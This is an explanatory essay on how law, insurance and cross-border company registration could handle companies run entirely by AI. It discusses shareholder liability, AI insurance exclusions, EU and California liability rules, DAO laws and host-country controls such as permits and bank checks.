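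It would give the 10% owner a strong reason to care about maintenance. Without the precaution, she receives $8,000 a year in dividends but bears $10,000 of expected losses, including the possible loss of her investment. With it, her dividend falls to $6,000 but her expected losses fall to $5,000. She should therefore insist on the precaution or sell her shares.

However, she could owe 49 times her $20,000 share of the company's assets. Many people would refuse to invest on those terms, even in a company worth running. Armour and Eidenmüller share this concern, because limited liability encourages people to fund risky new businesses and spread their money across several. A wealthy parent company might accept the risk more readily, since it could control the software and insure itself.

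The rule also makes the shares most attractive to people who couldn't pay. An owner could hold them through a shell company with no other assets, or sell them after a crash. Hansmann and Kraakman would prevent late sales by holding liable whoever owned the shares when the managers learned that claims were likely. Shell companies are harder to deal with, and Armour and Eidenmüller expect foreign companies and chains of ownership to make wealthy shareholders increasingly difficult to find. An LLC with no members would have no owner to hold liable. Insurance avoids this problem because the victim doesn't have to find an owner.

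### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers set prices from past losses, and companies run entirely by AI have hardly any history. Driverless cars at least produce records of miles and crashes. An insurer would have much less data for estimating how often a model hires someone illegally or pays a fraudster, and the company may replace the model before enough claims accumulate.

The worse problem is that many companies may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 500 robotaxi companies like the one above and collects $50 million a year in fair premiums. If their accidents are independent, it can expect about five claims a year, and more than ten only about once in 75 years. If one software fault would make all 500 cars crash, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 500 claims, which would cost $5 billion. The average yearly cost is still $50 million, but few insurers could survive a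 year with 500 claims.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. Such an exclusion would probably apply to a language model managing a taxi company, but might not apply to the software driving its cars. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI from several kinds of policy, including directors' liability.

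The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried about a single developer's mistake causing thousands of losses at once.

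Other insurers see AI risk as a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. In early 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, said it had insured them after they were certified under those standards.

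A risk that insurers exclude from general policies can still be insurable. Insurers added exclusions for data breaches to general liability policies in 2014, and many now sell separate cyber insurance. The new AI policies could develop in the same way. So far, though, they mostly cover particular tools in businesses that people run, which is a much smaller risk than covering every decision a company makes.

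Testing a model for an insurer could also cost more than a small company earns. The careful robotaxi company has $10,000 left after its premium, but a test of 30,000 decisions would cost $24,000 in model fees. If a fleet of companies shared the cost, the insurer would face the risk of them all failing together.

Armour and Eidenmüller think compulsory insurance should not be a serious barrier to new businesses. But if insurers refuse to cover AI-run companies, a law requiring insurance would in effect ban them. A government could sell the cover itself or pay the largest claims, as some governments do for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk, and companies would have less reason to reduce it unless the government charged a realistic premium.

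### What the law says now

The EU holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and a revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that this covers software, including AI, for products put on the market from 9 December 2026. If a defect in a car's driving software injures a pedestrian, she can claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She must still prove the defect, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

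The directive mainly makes manufacturers and developers pay, not the company using the AI, unless that company has substantially modified the product. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property that people use only for work or data that they use even partly for work. Only human beings can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. A supplier deceived by a shop's AI agent would therefore have to rely on other law, as would a customer who never received a refund.

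Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence in some cases. Armour and Eidenmüller opposed allowing the defence for self-driving corporations because it turns strict liability into negligence in practice. The defence could matter a lot for language models, whose behaviour often surprises their developers.

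A second EU law would have helped people sue companies that use AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would not have introduced strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still governs these claims and often requires proof of fault.

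Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The robotaxi company couldn't escape liability by saying that its software had postponed the brake repair on its own. But the rule, in Civil Code section 1714.46, leaves other defences available. The company could still argue that the postponed repair didn't cause the crash, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the developer was partly to blame.

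The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban leaves in place California's general rule, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as liability for a lack of ordinary care or skill. A victim who relies on that rule must still prove carelessness, and the ban does not increase the $200,000 she could collect.

A tribunal in British Columbia has also rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed. It found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the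 decision because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

*AI Accountability from the Outside In* finds the same approach in cases with much more at stake. Courts ask what the company did when it designed, released or supervised the AI, rather than whether the AI itself did wrong. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025 over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because it had warned users about errors. In Florida the same year, a judge refused to dismiss a mother's claims against Character Technologies and Google over a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties later settled.

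Developers may also be liable for the decisions their customers hand over to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which provided software that employers used to screen candidates. The judge reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. Petrin cautions that this reasoning depends on anti-discrimination law and may not apply outside it.

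The Florida jury in the Autopilot case found Tesla one-third responsible, even though a human was at the wheel. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla, Air Canada, Google and Workday are all large companies, so these cases did not test what a victim can recover when the company that used the AI has almost no assets.

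## Can national rules work if such companies can register anywhere?

If a country required every AI-run company to have insurance and a human director, founders could register their companies somewhere else. How much this matters depends on the rule. Courts generally apply the law of the place of registration to the company itself, including who may run it. What the company does in another country, such as hiring staff or driving cars, falls under that country's law.

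### How a company takes its law abroad

Suppose a robotaxi company registers in Wyoming but operates only in Munich. German law covers its driving and its treatment of staff, but Wyoming law governs whether it needs a human manager and what its founder has to disclose. LoPucki points out that the place of registration often also determines whether an injured person can claim against the owners. Lawyers call such matters "internal affairs", even though the last one affects people outside the company.

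Germany probably has to accept the Wyoming company under a 1954 treaty with the United States. EU countries also have to accept one another's companies. In the *Centros* case of 1999, a company wanted to do all its business in Denmark but was registered in Britain, which let its owners avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The EU's highest court ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch.

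A company can also change its place of registration later. LoPucki describes four ways:

- **Sale of assets:** The company forms a new company abroad, sells it everything and closes.
- **Merger:** It forms a new company abroad and merges into it.
- **Conversion:** It remains the same company but exchanges one jurisdiction's company law for another's.
- **Dual registration:** Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company register there while it still exists under its home law. If its home country becomes hostile, it can leave quickly.

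A company can move its registration to another country without moving a car or an employee. When LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions in 2018, six let companies move their registration both in and out by at least one route, while China and Japan allowed neither. The EU has since told its members to block cross-border conversions meant to evade the law, but this doesn't stop a founder from registering in a lenient country from the start.

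Moving a company's registration doesn't usually cancel its old debts. A merger or conversion carries them over, and courts can often undo a sale designed to leave creditors unpaid. The main benefit of moving is escaping rules about how the company is run in future.

### Where is the manager if the manager is software?

Some European countries have traditionally used a "real seat" test, which applies the law of the place where a company's day-to-day management happens. Using this test, a Munich court held in 2021 that a British company managed from Germany no longer counted as a limited company there after Brexit, which can leave its owners personally liable.

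Armour and Eidenmüller argue that the test offers little protection against self-driving corporations, because the owner can place the real seat wherever the company is registered. That would mean moving people if the managers were human, but renting a server in the right place might be enough for software.

It may be unclear where the software is running. A language model might run in a data centre in Finland for one request and in Ohio for the next, and the company using it may not know which. A court could look instead for the person who can replace the software, but an LLC with no members has no such person.

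California, Japan and India have rules that depend on where a company mainly operates. Such a rule would easily cover the Munich taxi company, because its cars have to be in Munich, but it would work badly for a company that sells digital reports in forty countries.

LoPucki expects little from these rules even where they apply. California's version mostly covers matters such as shareholder meetings and the election of directors, which are unimportant if software controls the company. A legislature could fix that by requiring a human director.

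### Why states might compete to be lax

Armour and Eidenmüller predicted that countries would race towards lax rules, at least in the short run. Many countries have made AI investment a priority, and strict regulation doesn't attract investors. They mention Swiss fears that Zug, a centre for cryptocurrency businesses, would lose out to countries with even looser laws.

Registration fees give governments another reason to be lenient. Whitney Ward of Registered Agents Inc. said that filing fees brought Wyoming just under $60 million in 2025 (Merzbach, 2026, *Wyoming ranks 6th in the nation for new businesses formed in May*). Starting a company there costs $100 and doesn't require a local office. Ward, whose firm sells registration services, also said that one of the state's attractions is that it requires little personal information.

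The fees help pay for Wyoming's schools and bridges, but the state loses nothing when a company registered there causes an accident in Munich. LoPucki concludes that competition for fees leads to "no meaningful regulation at all". He thinks rules to detect or prevent AI-run companies would work only if nearly every jurisdiction adopted them.

### Did laws for DAOs start a race?

US state laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) offer a partial test. HSF Kramer's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* (2022) found about 466 registrations in Wyoming by July 2022, 49 in Vermont and fewer than five in Tennessee. It was impossible to tell how many were active, and none of the best-known DAOs had registered.

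Those numbers are small. At $100 each, Wyoming's 466 registrations would have brought in $46,600. According to Ward, founders formed at least 23,224 businesses of all kinds in Wyoming in May 2026 alone, about fifty times the 466 registrations.

Other jurisdictions followed anyway. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services lists New Hampshire and Utah alongside the three early states. Wyoming added a law for nonprofit DAOs in 2024 (Schwartz, 2024, *Wyoming wants to become the Delaware of DAOs with new crypto law*). The Marshall Islands began with nonprofit DAOs and then sought profit-making ones too (Blockworks, *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*).

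But states did more than copy and loosen each other's laws. *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation* (Nord, 2023), an official memo for Wyoming's legislators, describes a plan in Utah to check that DAOs were genuine before accepting them. In 2022, Wyoming let officials dissolve a new DAO if its founders didn't identify its smart contract.

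In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, the law scholar Blaszczyk argues that there was no race to the bottom because the special DAO laws are stricter than ordinary LLC law. Wyoming, for example, dissolves a DAO LLC once no human controls it or it has taken no action for a year. Several prominent projects used ordinary Delaware LLCs instead. He adds that nobody has yet done a quantitative study of how well the special laws work.

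This is good evidence against a race to pass ever-looser special laws. It is less reassuring about whether founders could set up a company with no human in charge, because Blaszczyk's explanation is that ordinary LLC law is already as permissive as they could want. Someone who wanted such a company would avoid Wyoming's DAO form and try Bayern's untested method with an ordinary LLC.

Some organisations have asked for more official oversight. In May 2025, Nouns DAO (2025) urged Wyoming to add optional registration to its law for nonprofit DAOs, partly because banks' identity checks were an obstacle. A company that needs a bank account may want a government to vouch for it, contrary to LoPucki's assumption that companies want no regulation.

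### Who wants AI-run companies now?

Argentina and Delaware have gone furthest in trying to attract companies run by AI, and both have been more cautious than the prediction suggests. Argentina's government now wants each company to have a responsible human, and Delaware's draft would admit only selected companies to its trial, conditions that an ordinary LLC doesn't face.

Armour and Eidenmüller thought Delaware would be unwise to join a race to the bottom. They suggested it could instead offer a "legal operating system" for AI, and so persuade others that federal or international regulation was unnecessary. The draft resembles that strategy, since the company leading the project specialises in turning law into software. But it is too early to say whether other states will undercut Delaware.

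### One company form for the EU

The European Commission has proposed "EU Inc", an optional company form with common rules across the EU. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in January 2026 that founders would be able to register one online within 48 hours.

For AI-run companies, the important question is who may be a director. Since 2004, an older EU company form, the *Societas Europaea*, has allowed a company to sit on the board if national law permits it, but that company must name a human to act for it. If EU Inc left the question entirely to national law, founders could register in the most permissive country and operate throughout the EU.

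Requiring every EU Inc to have a human director would prevent that only in companies that use the form. The form is optional, so a founder who disliked the requirement could choose a national one instead. To set a minimum standard, the EU would have to change the rules for national companies too. Armour and Eidenmüller consider the EU one of the few places where this is realistic, because its laws can bind every member state.

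### What the host country can still control

The company still needs customers, money and suppliers wherever it is registered. LoPucki accepts that a country can seize assets within its borders and require companies to follow its rules to do business there. He observes that governments have mostly chosen not to use these powers to regulate how foreign companies are run. Governments regularly use them for other purposes.

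Under anti-money-laundering law, for example, a German bank has to check who owns or controls a Wyoming company before opening an account for it, just as it would for a German company. Since 2022, Britain has also required foreign companies that own land there to register their beneficial owners, and those that don't comply generally can't sell the land.

Product safety law works similarly. Since December 2024, most consumer products sold in the EU have needed a business based there that is responsible for them. If a defective product comes from outside the EU, an injured person can often claim compensation from the importer. These rules don't depend on who sits on the foreign manufacturer's board, because authorities and victims can pursue a business in the EU.

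Munich could do the same for robotaxis by refusing a permit unless the company had insurance and a local person authorised to stop the cars. The table shows which of the controls discussed so far would still work if the company registered abroad.

| Control | Would it still work? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human director, permitted goals | Mostly not | They belong to the law of the place of registration |
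| Pro rata liability for shareholders | Often not | Courts often apply the law of the place of registration |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, as a condition of a local permit | The company can't operate legally without the permit |
| Limits on automated dismissals | Yes, for local staff | Employment law applies where people work |
| Identification of owners | Partly | Local banks must ask, but the company may bank elsewhere |
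| Tax | Partly | Sales taxes usually depend on where customers are, but some taxes on profit depend on where managers work |
| Seizure of assets | Only for assets in the country | A car is easy to seize, money abroad is not |

Host-country controls are therefore strongest for companies with a physical presence. The company selling digital reports has no local cars or staff, and customers can pay it from abroad. Companies of this kind are also likely to be the first that AI can run.

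Legal ties between countries or states can also weaken the controls. EU countries have to justify restrictions on companies from other member states, so Bavaria may have more freedom to exclude a Cayman Islands company than an Irish one. Similarly, US states may not unduly restrict interstate commerce.

### Cutting off the software

A digital company still depends on other businesses, such as web hosts and model developers. US regulators used this dependence against Ooki DAO, an unregistered trading platform. According to the regulators, its founders had expected its structure to put it beyond regulators' reach. In 2023, a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and web hosts to stop providing access to its site.

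A government could similarly order a model developer to close a company's account. If Andon Market's agent broke the law, for example, a US court could order Anthropic to close the account even if a foreign company owned the shop. A country with no major developer of its own could threaten to restrict a foreign developer's local sales, though a small country might have little influence.

This would not stop a company that downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers. If the company rented computers instead, a court could take action against their owner, but the company might copy its software to another country first.

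### What an international agreement would add

Armour and Eidenmüller call it naive to rely on countries to cooperate voluntarily. They recommend model laws, which international bodies draft and countries may adopt. This can work to some extent, since Utah and New Hampshire both based their DAO laws partly on a model law from the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications. But Utah changed the model law before passing it, and any country can ignore one.

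LoPucki's demand for nearly universal adoption makes sense for rules that apply at registration, because a company registered in one lenient country can operate in all the others. An agreement to control market access could work with fewer members. If the EU, the United States and a few other large economies refused permits and bank accounts to any company without insurance and an identifiable human, registering elsewhere would be much less useful. The United States would be hard to persuade, since it has exempted its own companies from its ownership register.

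Countries could also help victims by enforcing one another's judgments. If a Munich court awards damages to a pedestrian, officials can seize the company's cars in Germany, but they can't reach its money in Wyoming unless a US court enforces the judgment. EU countries and Britain already apply a 2019 Hague convention that makes many such judgments enforceable between its members, including those for physical injuries caused in the country where the court sits. The convention doesn't help if the company has no money in any member country.
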